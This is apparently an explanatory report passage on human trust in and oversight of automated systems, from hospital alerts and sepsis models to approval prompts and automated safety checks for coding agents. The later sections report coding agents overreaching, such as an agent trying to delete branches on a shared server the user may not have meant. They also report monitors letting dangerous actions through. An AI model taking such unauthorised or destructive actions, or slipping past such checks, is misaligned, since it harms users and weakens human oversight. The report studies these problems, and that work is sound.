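The nurse in the section on thresholds should answer any alert with a PPV above 9%. If the two grades of an alert have PPVs of 3% and 30%, she should answer only the higher grade. If they have PPVs of 15% and 40%, she should answer both, and the grades can only help her decide which patient to see first.

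A low grade could also help by prompting people to look harder at the evidence. The 2024 experiment tested this by giving every student one block of missions with a fuller explanation and one with less explanation. The fuller explanation helped no more on low-confidence recommendations than on high-confidence ones. The paper suggests that the students had time to check everything because they had only one task, while participants in the studies where graded alarms helped also had other work. Grades may therefore be more useful on a busy ward than in this laboratory.

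Pharmer and colleagues found a similar result with a program that advised students how to steer a ship away from a collision. Showing the program's confidence beside its advice brought no benefit, but explaining before the task what the program took into account did seem to help. In an earlier version of the study, students had followed the program's advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They were especially reluctant to turn left, which goes against the usual rule of passing behind the other ship. Pharmer and colleagues then added this rule to the program's calculation and told a new group of students about the change. This group followed the advice more often and steered more safely. However, the program's advice had also changed, so the explanation may account for only part of the improvement.

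### Why reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation can fail to expose a mistake. If a program misreads a patient's record, its explanation will usually include the same error, yet can look as orderly as an explanation of good advice. A busy reader may see that reasons are given, assume the program is competent, and not examine them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

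Results from newer experiments are more mixed. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the fuller explanation showed which conditions the program had considered and how it had calculated each vehicle's score. With it, students accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject more of the wrong ones, although the display contained the evidence they needed. For example, if the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. Spotting such an error did not prove that the recommendation was wrong, because some of the right recommendations also contained errors too small to change the answer.

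An explanation can increase the number of good decisions even if it doesn't help people catch more mistakes. In an invented example, a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without an explanation, a person accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, which makes 75 good decisions. With an explanation, she accepts 67 of the right ones and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones, which makes 82. This improvement is useful if the problem is disuse, but not if the organisation relies on her to catch the program's mistakes.

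The 2024 paper also cites work by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency made people reject fewer wrong recommendations, as Bansal and colleagues had found. Experiments published in 2025 do not settle the question:

- In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), higher transparency improved accuracy, speed and workload, but feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not improve accuracy.
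- In Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, more transparency led to faster decisions but not to more accurate ones.
- In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people studied extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their performance only when they had one.

Designers should measure how an explanation affects acceptance of right advice separately from how it affects acceptance of wrong advice. Overall acceptance or user satisfaction can rise whether people are accepting more right advice or more wrong advice.

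### Reasons that make an answer cheaper to check

The main reply to this evidence is that most explanations in such experiments did not make the advice easier to check. People often skip checking when assessing the explanation takes as much work as solving the original problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They used mazes, which suit the purpose because anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. When a maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the system's answer easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

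In many real tasks, the system can show evidence that the user can check. A coding agent that claims to have fixed a bug can show a test that failed before the change and passes now. The developer can run that test himself instead of having to evaluate a long explanation of the agent's approach. The test is only a partial check, since the agent may have written one that misses the fault. A drug alert can link to the laboratory result that triggered it, so the nurse can see at once if the sample came from last year.

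Showing a system's reasons helps less when nobody can verify its judgement at the time. If a program predicts that a patient will return to hospital within a month, a doctor can't confirm the prediction from a list of the five factors that contributed most to it. She can check whether the factors are true of her patient, which may reveal an error in the patient's record. But if all five are true, she has learned little about whether the program combined them sensibly. The program's past accuracy on similar patients is likely to be more useful to her than its reasons.

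### Stated confidence in language models

A language model can attach a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm not sure" to any answer. Its stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90% of the answers it labels as 90% certain are correct. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots with people on tasks that included predicting football results and answering trivia questions. The chatbots' confidence judgements were about as accurate as people's. Both tended to be overconfident, but the chatbots, unlike people, often failed to adjust their confidence after doing badly.

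Users usually see an answer without a confidence percentage, and they judge it by its wording. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that the hedging matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, people became better at judging how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

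Hedging can be useful, but only if it varies with the chance of error. If an assistant adds a warning to every reply, the warning cannot help people decide which replies to check, and they will learn to skip it, as they do other alerts that never change.

In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with an older kind of system. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Like the path through a maze, sources probably help because the reader can check them, in this case by opening one to see whether it supports the claim.

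Developers have since replaced the models in these studies with stronger ones, so an organisation should test the model it uses. It can give the model questions from the organisation's own work, group the answers by stated confidence and have experts mark them. If a coding assistant labels 400 answers as 90% certain and 300 of them are right, the display should show 75%, or "about three in four", for answers in that group. The organisation has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, since the old figures may no longer apply.

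### Rewriting one alert

*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* provides real figures for an alert that a hospital might show before a patient's next cancer treatment. In a simulated deployment, nausea got worse after 9.2% of all treatments but after 28.5% of those with an alarm. The alarms preceded 34.5% of the cases in which it got worse. Suppose that the hospital starts with this alert:

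"High risk of nausea."

A nurse cannot tell from this whether the patient is ill now or may be later, so the first improvement is to state the prediction in full: "Nausea may get worse after the next treatment." This takes her an extra second or two to read. A small status light on the main screen can show that the program is working normally and has up-to-date records. If every alert said so, she would soon stop reading that sentence because it would nearly always be the same, so the alert can mention the data only when some are missing. The light has to be visible even when there are no alerts, because otherwise a program that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no problems.

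The alert then gives its track record: "Nausea got worse after 28 in 100 alerts like this, compared with 9 in 100 treatments overall." Without the comparison, a nurse might conclude from "28 in 100" that the alert is usually wrong and dismiss it, even though it marks a patient at about three times the average risk. Even with the comparison, an honest figure will lead some people to ignore the alert, particularly if they can't check it quickly. The designer should accept this if responding to the alert takes a lot of effort. If the response takes little effort, such as asking the patient one question, the alert can state it so that the nurse can weigh the effort against the risk.

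*From perception to response*, a review of monitors for hospital patients, recommends reporting a predictive value with its numerator, its denominator and the method used to decide which alerts were right. A figure of 28% is much less reliable if it is based on seven alerts than if it is based on 700. Few nurses need these details during a shift, so the details can go on a page that opens from the alert.

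The hospital can then add the evidence, as in this invented example: "Reasons: vomited after the last treatment (note of 3 May); anti-nausea drug stopped on 10 May." Each reason should be a fact the nurse can confirm, with a link to its entry in the record. If the drug was never stopped, she can discount the alert and correct the record. The designer should include only the reasons that contributed most to the alert, because each one takes time to check and a long list may make a wrong alert more convincing.

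Finally, the alert should state a limit that could change her decision about this patient, such as "Does not include symptoms reported by phone." She may know that the patient called yesterday. A general disclaimer that the program can make mistakes would take as long to read and wouldn't help her decide.

| Part of the alert | Wording | Approximate words | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "Nausea may get worse after the next treatment." | 8 | Very little |
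| Track record | "Nausea got worse after 28 in 100 alerts like this, compared with 9 in 100 treatments overall." | 17 | She has to compare two figures; she may dismiss the alert |
| Evidence | "Reasons: vomited after the last treatment (note of 3 May); anti-nausea drug stopped on 10 May." | 16 | Time to check two entries; may make a wrong alert more convincing |
| Limit | "Does not include symptoms reported by phone." | 7 | She may have to ask a colleague or the patient |

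The full alert has about 48 words. At roughly four words a second, it takes 12 seconds to read, while the original takes one. If the hospital shows it 1,000 times a month, staff will spend about three more hours a month reading it, before they check anything. The paper's simulation covered several symptoms, and with an alarm rate of 10% per symptom, more than a third of treatments had at least one alarm. If every alert were this long, staff would soon stop reading to the end. The hospital could show the prediction and the track record first and let the nurse open the rest, which is close to what Vogl and colleagues recommend for pilots.

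The alert still leaves out an important limit, which is that about two thirds of the cases in which nausea got worse came without an alarm. The published figures imply that nausea got worse after about 7 in 100 treatments without an alarm, only slightly fewer than the 9 in 100 overall, so the absence of an alarm is almost no reassurance. Nurses need to know this when they are looking at a patient without an alert, so the hospital has to put the information somewhere else, such as on the patient list or in the training staff receive before they start using the program.

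## Introducing a system to people who ignored the last one

An alert's wording makes no difference to someone who closes it unread. If a hospital replaces a poor drug-checking program with a much better one, a nurse who has learned to close the old alerts will probably close the new ones too, so she won't find out that they are better. UXmatters' *UX Research Insights* (2025) gives an anecdotal example of IT operators who kept ignoring alerts from an AI monitoring dashboard because of past false alarms.

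### How slowly a reputation changes

In an invented example, a nurse has checked 200 alerts from the old program and found 10 of them right, so she puts its PPV at 5%. The new program has a PPV of 40% and raises ten alerts per shift. If she judges by all the alerts she has ever checked, old and new, then after checking *n* new ones her estimate is on average

(10 + 0.4n) / (200 + n)

She has to check 150 new alerts before her estimate reaches even 20%, half the true figure. How long this takes depends on how many she still checks:

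| Share of new alerts she checks | Alerts checked in 20 shifts | Her estimate after 20 shifts | Shifts until she estimates 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 22.5% | 15 |
| One in four | 50 | 12% | 60 |
| One in 20 | 10 | 6.7% | 300 |
| None | 0 | 5% | Never |

Real people may check more as their opinion of a system improves. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If the nurse did this, she would start by checking one alert in 20, and would still need about 120 shifts, most of a working year, to reach an estimate that 20% of alerts are true.

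A hospital can speed this up by showing her how more of the new alerts turned out or by giving her a reason to discount the old ones. If she gave the 200 old alerts only the weight of 20, ten checks would bring her estimate to about 17%.

### Running silently on local data

Before showing staff the new alerts, the hospital can run the program in the background, recording the alerts it would have raised, and have experts judge a sample of them. If the program performs poorly, staff won't have seen its bad alerts and learned to distrust it.

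Results from other hospitals are no substitute for local ones. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than ranking patients at random, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on each hospital's own records.

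Local training did not remove the differences. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while another could set it at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, also describe problems with the setting, the input data and the outcome when they tried to implement a published septic shock score.

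A silent trial can also mislead if it counts alerts that come too late. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, one accuracy figure for Epic's first version fell from 87% to 53% when evaluators used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model's predictions had relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The hospital should therefore count an alert as a success only if it comes before staff act.

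It also has to decide what counts as one alert. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the second version's PPV was 13% to 26% when each hospital stay counted once. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When every score above the threshold counted separately, and was correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV was 2% to 4%. If the program keeps repeating its alert for the same patient, staff will experience a PPV closer to the lower range. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeats, and they modelled a rule that blocks a second alert for eight hours.

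During the trial, the hospital should also log the old program's alerts to compare both programs on the same patients. It needs enough judged alerts for a meaningful comparison. Even then, a silent trial cannot measure how staff will respond, because they haven't seen the new program's alerts.

### Retiring the old alerts and changing the look

Once the new program has passed its silent trial, the hospital should check for hidden dangers in switching off the alerts it replaces, as with any cut, and then switch them off before staff see the new ones. If the old program keeps running and raises as many alerts as the new one, a nurse who can't tell them apart will see a combined PPV of 22.5% instead of the new program's 40%.

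A US community hospital switched off its old sepsis alert when it introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of the hospital's doctors and nurses, all of whom preferred TREWS. The old alert had fired whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. One physician found it irritating because it kept prompting staff to repeat a blood test, even after someone had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The hospital had kept no records of the old alerts, so Henry and colleagues could not compare the accuracy of the two systems.

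The new alerts should also look and sound different from the old ones. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, but the example of the air traffic alarms suggested that people may ignore every alarm that sounds like one they distrust. A new name, position and sound give the nurse some reason not to judge the new program by her 200 old alerts. But a hospital can only do this honestly if the program has changed too, and staff are unlikely to believe a third relaunch.

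Making the new alerts more forceful may lead people to answer more false alarms. In experiments, people respond more to a distrusted alarm if it sounds more urgent, but the urgency doesn't help them judge whether the alarm is right.

### Telling users what changed

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether it helps to tell people that a detector's false-alarm rate has changed. Seventy students looked for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. In two blocks of 100 images, a detector drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. Its overall accuracy was 83% in both, but it made different kinds of error:

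| Setting | False alarms on 50 images without a mine | Misses on 50 images with a mine | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 (12%) | 11 | 87% |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 (24%) | 5 | 79% |

Before each block, the researchers told one group which setting the detector was on, how many false alarms to expect, and whether it might find more or fewer mines. The other group was told none of this. The informed students trusted the detector more and were about equally willing to report a mine under both settings. The uninformed students reported mines more readily when the detector was set to do so, although mines were no more common.

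The information did not make anyone better at finding mines. When the detector had the higher false-alarm rate, students in both groups were slightly worse at telling mines from harmless objects than when they worked without it after some practice. So an announcement can raise trust in a system that isn't improving the work, and a hospital should not treat higher trust as proof that the introduction succeeded.

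The script was also confusing because it told students that the detector would give a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials". These were percentages of the images without a mine, so anyone who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. Knocton and colleagues suggest testing the PPV instead, which is also easier for a user to apply. Their students had never used the detector before, so the experiment did not test whether an announcement overcomes distrust left by an earlier system.

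The clinicians who used TREWS cared more about where the system had been tested than about how it worked. None fully understood its machine learning, and they did not think knowing its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. An emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his or her own. Many clinicians used TREWS because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, or because they had read how its developers tested it. They also valued being able to question the developers and adjust the sensitivity of alerts on their unit. A hospital can answer the physician's question with results from its silent trial, for example: "Over the past two months on this ward, 40 in 100 of the new alerts were right, compared with 5 in 100 of the old ones."

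### Starting where errors are cheap

The first users will tell everyone else what they think of a system, so it makes sense to begin with people who can recognise a mistake and work where a mistake does little harm. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, did this at a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as junior analysts and built an AI agent that investigates alerts and drafts a report. They used it on their own cases first, and offered it to other analysts only when they felt able to rely on its reports. They chose analysts whom the managers considered experienced.

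These analysts used the agent for the last four months of a 14-month study. They could choose whether to use it for each case, and the researchers had briefed them on its limits. The agent could read the centre's systems but not change them, so an investigation that went wrong only wasted time. The analysts reused its output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it cut the time per case by 30% to 50% for the heaviest users, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

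Banstola and colleagues attribute much of this to how easily analysts could check the reports, which presented the evidence in the same form as a manual investigation. They later added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. Analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions to suit their routines. Those who rewrote more seemed to trust the agent more, though they may have rewritten more because they already liked it.

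The 90% figure is encouraging about disuse but provides little evidence about misuse, since an analyst who pasted in every report unread would reuse 100% of them. The study also took place at a single site, with volunteers and no comparison group. A hospital that copies the approach should expect a more mixed response from staff who did not volunteer.

A hospital introducing drug alerts could start on one ward with a few types that a nurse can check in seconds and for which a wrong response does little harm. The trust she gains in these alerts may not extend to alerts for more dangerous drugs, and it shouldn't automatically, because the program may be less accurate for them. The hospital needs local accuracy figures for each new type of alert before adding it.

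### Showing outcomes after each alert

In the invented example, the nurse learns slowly because she sees how an alert turned out only if she checks it herself. The hospital can help by sending her the outcomes of the alerts she dismissed. If she checks one alert in 20, she would then learn from all 200 alerts she receives in 20 shifts, instead of only the ten she checked.

In interviews, Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before a patient had obvious symptoms. The clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or cases in which someone dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. But people often predict their own behaviour badly. Feedback did not improve accuracy in the 2025 experiment on calibrating reliance.

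Raw outcomes can also be misleading. If a nurse responds to a correct warning and the patient recovers, the warning may look false in the record. If the hospital counts only patients who became ill, a program that helps staff prevent harm will seem to get worse. The hospital should therefore report experts' verdicts on a sample of alerts. It should give false alerts as much prominence as correct ones, because a newsletter that describes only the lives the program saved would teach staff to follow it in every case.

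### Training with failures

A person's first experiences with a system may influence how they treat it for a long time. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants sorted simulated security alerts using an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Some came to accept its recommendations faster and with less scrutiny. Others saw misleading recommendations early on and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it had improved. Both patterns tended to persist.

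A hospital would fear this result, but the evidence is weak. Malamas and Koutras report no sample size or statistical tests, and not all participants were security analysts. They also state that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour. If so, everyone received the same early errors, and those who became sceptical may have noticed the errors when others didn't, or been more suspicious to begin with. Showing that timing caused the difference would require a second group that received the errors later.

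Training can still take account of both patterns. Staff who practise only on cases that the program gets right don't learn what its mistakes look like, and the first real mistake may shock them. Knocton and colleagues showed all their students an example of each of the four possible results (hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection) before they used the detector. A hospital can do the same with cases from its silent trial. It might choose a warning that saved time, a false one caused by an out-of-date record, and a sick patient for whom the program gave no warning, and ask the nurse what she could have checked in each case.

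A few vivid failures could also make the program seem worse than it is. Trainers should give the real proportions alongside the examples, or use a random sample of past alerts for part of the practice. If 40% of alerts are right, a nurse who reviews 50 in an afternoon will see about 20 right ones and complete a third of the checks she needs to reach an estimate of 20%.

### Repairing trust after a failure

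The program may make a serious mistake even after a careful introduction. Malamas and Koutras found that people were more likely to change how they treated the tool after a serious failure than after a gradual improvement. They cite earlier research in which bad experiences with an AI system mattered more than good ones. A hospital may therefore need many good results to make up for one bad one, and it can't rely on staff noticing that the program has improved.

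Staff surveys are weak evidence that a repair has worked. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* (2026), reductions in reported trust did not consistently change how much people relied on the system.

The hospital should measure the share of correct alerts that staff act on and the share of wrong ones they dismiss, before and after the repair. If the failure has a known cause, the hospital can switch off the affected type of alert, fix the fault and run the alerts silently again before staff see them. Staff can then see that the problem was limited to one function, which gives them less reason to distrust the rest. If nobody has found the cause, low trust may be justified, and the hospital should not try to repair it.

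### Two sepsis warnings

The early records of Epic's model and TREWS look very different. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an external validation of Epic's first version, published by Wong and colleagues in 2021, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it.

| | Epic's first version | TREWS |
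|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 33% | 82% |
| PPV | 12% | 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated |
| Response | Staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023 | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts, and 73% within three hours |

The TREWS figures come from two years of data on 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals, with 31,591 alerts. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the studies covered different patients and the PPV for TREWS leaves out the 11% of alerts that nobody evaluated. Acknowledging an alert may also take less thought than evaluating one. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the 13% figure, which may not come from the hospital where the model's PPV was 12%. Still, these differences do not easily explain such a large gap in response.

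Patients seemed to do better when clinicians responded to TREWS quickly. Among the 6,877 patients who met the criteria for sepsis in a prospective study by Adams and colleagues (2022), mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1 points), after adjustment for other differences between the patients. According to *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, another 2022 study, by Henry and colleagues, linked TREWS to antibiotics starting 1.85 hours sooner.

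Neither result proves that TREWS saved lives, although several reviews describe it as if it did. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, for example, presents the lower mortality as the effect of acting on the alert. But the researchers did not randomise which alerts got a fast response. Clinicians may have confirmed an alert quickly because the patient had typical symptoms that were easy to recognise and treat. A patient with unusual symptoms may have waited longer and been more likely to die anyway. On a busy night, a ward may respond late to alerts and also give worse care in other ways. Researchers can adjust for what is in the records, but the records seldom show how stretched a ward was.

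The comparison also does not measure what the system adds. All of these patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, and some of the doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours would have recognised the sepsis without it. To measure the system's effect, a hospital group could introduce it on randomly chosen wards and compare all the patients with sepsis there with all those on the other wards.

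It is just as hard to say why clinicians responded to TREWS. Its alerts were right more often, the hospital in the interview study had removed the old alert, and the developers held educational sessions and made changes that staff asked for. One of these changes delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction that a doctor could verify. This reduced the advance warning but gave staff alerts they could believe. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the early involvement of clinicians a major contributing factor, but acknowledges that the two systems differed in too many ways to single out one cause. The TREWS record is consistent with most of the steps above but doesn't show which of them mattered.

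### What researchers have found since

A randomised trial in Thailand provides stronger evidence that such a warning can change treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the group with a machine-learning alert received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial tested a different system at a single centre, so it does not show whether TREWS reduces deaths. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured patient outcomes or treatment after staff started using a system.

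Epic's second version is clearly better than the first. At thresholds that catch 60% of cases, its PPV in the four health systems was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. At least 74% of the new alerts would still be false at these thresholds. All four systems had used the first version for live alerts before they switched, so their staff were in the same situation as the nurse in the example, but with a much smaller improvement to notice. Wong and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether staff began to respond more. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

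It is also unclear whether people's use of such systems improves over the years. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 papers by how long after a system's introduction the researchers collected their data. Complaints about poor design and a bad fit with the work appeared in every period, which suggests such problems persist unless someone fixes them early. After six months, users seemed more skilled and began to question the data behind the recommendations. In studies two to five years after introduction, clinicians often combined the advice with their own judgment and rejected it when the two did not match.

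These papers studied different systems in different hospitals, so the pattern may reflect which systems survived long enough to be studied. A poor system that a hospital abandoned in its first year would not appear in the later results. Newton and colleagues advise hospitals to measure perceived benefits within the first year, before the system becomes so routine that staff stop noticing what it does. Almost half the papers covered only the first six months, and none examined how new employees take up an existing system. A new nurse may learn from her colleagues to close the alerts before she has judged any herself, so the hospital should repeat its training and show current results whenever people join.

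## Deciding which outputs a person must review

Once staff start following a system's advice, the organisation has to decide which outputs they should still check. Requiring a person to approve every output can easily demand more attention than staff have.

### How much one person can check

Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for 400 approvals a day. If he spends 30 seconds on each, they take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Spending three seconds on each cuts the total to 20 minutes, but three seconds is barely enough time to read a long command, let alone work out what it would do. If his employer requires all 400 approvals and also expects a normal day's work, he will probably spend close to three seconds on each.

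The employer can instead start from the time he has. An hour a day is enough for 120 checks of 30 seconds, so the other 280 actions need some other protection. What he achieves in that hour depends on which 120 he sees. In this invented example, a 30-second check catches 80% of harmful commands and a three-second glance catches 10%:

| What the developer does | Time per day | Harmful commands caught |
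|---|---|---|
| Glances at all 400 | 20 minutes | 10% |
| Checks all 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 80% |
| Checks 120 at random | 1 hour | 24% |
| Checks 120 that include nine in ten of the harmful ones | 1 hour | 72% |

If the commands he reviews are selected well, he catches almost as many harmful ones as he would by checking everything, in less than a third of the time. The example assumes he checks the last command as carefully as the first, which is optimistic because attention declines over a long run of harmless cases.

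In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write. Half reported both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision tasks were very or extremely demanding. An employer who counts only the hours an agent saves may therefore overestimate how much careful checking developers can still do.

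### What makes an output worth checking

The most obvious outputs to review are those that could do serious, irreversible harm. Developers already seem to think this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Most were comfortable giving an agent limited, low-risk access, but they were stricter about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions.

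If people can easily reverse an action, they can often review it later, along with other actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files inside a project without a check because developers can review the edits afterwards through version control, which keeps the earlier versions. But someone has to notice a mistake while it can still be reversed. A faulty edit made on Monday may reach customers by Friday.

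Human review also adds more when the reviewer knows something the system does not. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate copies of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on his own computer. The agent could not have worked out which he meant by using more computing power. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

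In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. When asked where an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

Finally, reviewers can catch only the errors they can see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that display "Allow this action?" without any context and others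 that show every change to a file. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without a close look, though this may be because careful people tend to do both.

These considerations can point in different directions, as in this invented list:

| Agent's action | Worst likely result | Can anyone undo it? | What only the developer knows | Is an error visible? | Review |
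|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Broken feature | Yes | How the feature should behave | Yes, beside the old text | With other edits, before release |
| Delete old branches | Lost work | Sometimes | Which branches he meant | Yes, if the prompt lists them | Before the agent acts |
| Change how customers pay | Wrong bills | Partly | What the company promised them | Yes, in a written plan | The plan first, then the change |
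| Run an unfamiliar script | Stolen passwords | No | Nothing | No | None; run it where it cannot reach any passwords |

The script is the most dangerous item, but a developer who sees only its name can do little more than guess whether it is safe, so his approval would provide little real oversight. The company should show him what the script does, have someone else examine it, or limit the damage it can do.

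### Approving commands in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts when the agent asked them to approve its actions one at a time. But they rejected 39% of its plans.

At some point, 62% of users had also either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" after the fortieth harmless command may also be allowing a harmful one he has not thought of.

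Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. To compare it with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

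The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline is a comparison between different people and does not directly show that individuals got worse.

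Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that the check let through. From these figures, we can calculate what would happen if a person and the check worked together:

| Who can stop a command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The tester alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The check alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |
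| Only both together | 137 (13.0%) |

If either the check or the person could stop a command, the person would add less than one percentage point. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed. If the person could overrule the check and did so for every command he would have approved himself, almost all of the check's benefit would disappear. The last row is a worst case, because real users would probably pay more attention to a command that the check had just blocked.

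Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, but users could choose another setting. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the following week. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### How far to trust these figures

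Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers did not work on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and knew less than a real developer about which files mattered. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 89% is also worth comparing with Anthropic's earlier finding that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and its continuing advice to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure personally.

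The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because Anthropic expects most prompts to concern safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve. The 39% rejection rate for plans does not measure vigilance, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. But it does suggest that people engage more when asked what they want, which they know better than the agent does.

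Anthropic's data from real use have a similar weakness. Among sessions flagged by its safety monitoring, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

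People did much better in an independent experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, and those who approved actions one at a time stopped about 60% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorised. However, the figures imply that seven of the 18 actions overreached, which gave participants plenty of reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is probably closer to ordinary work.

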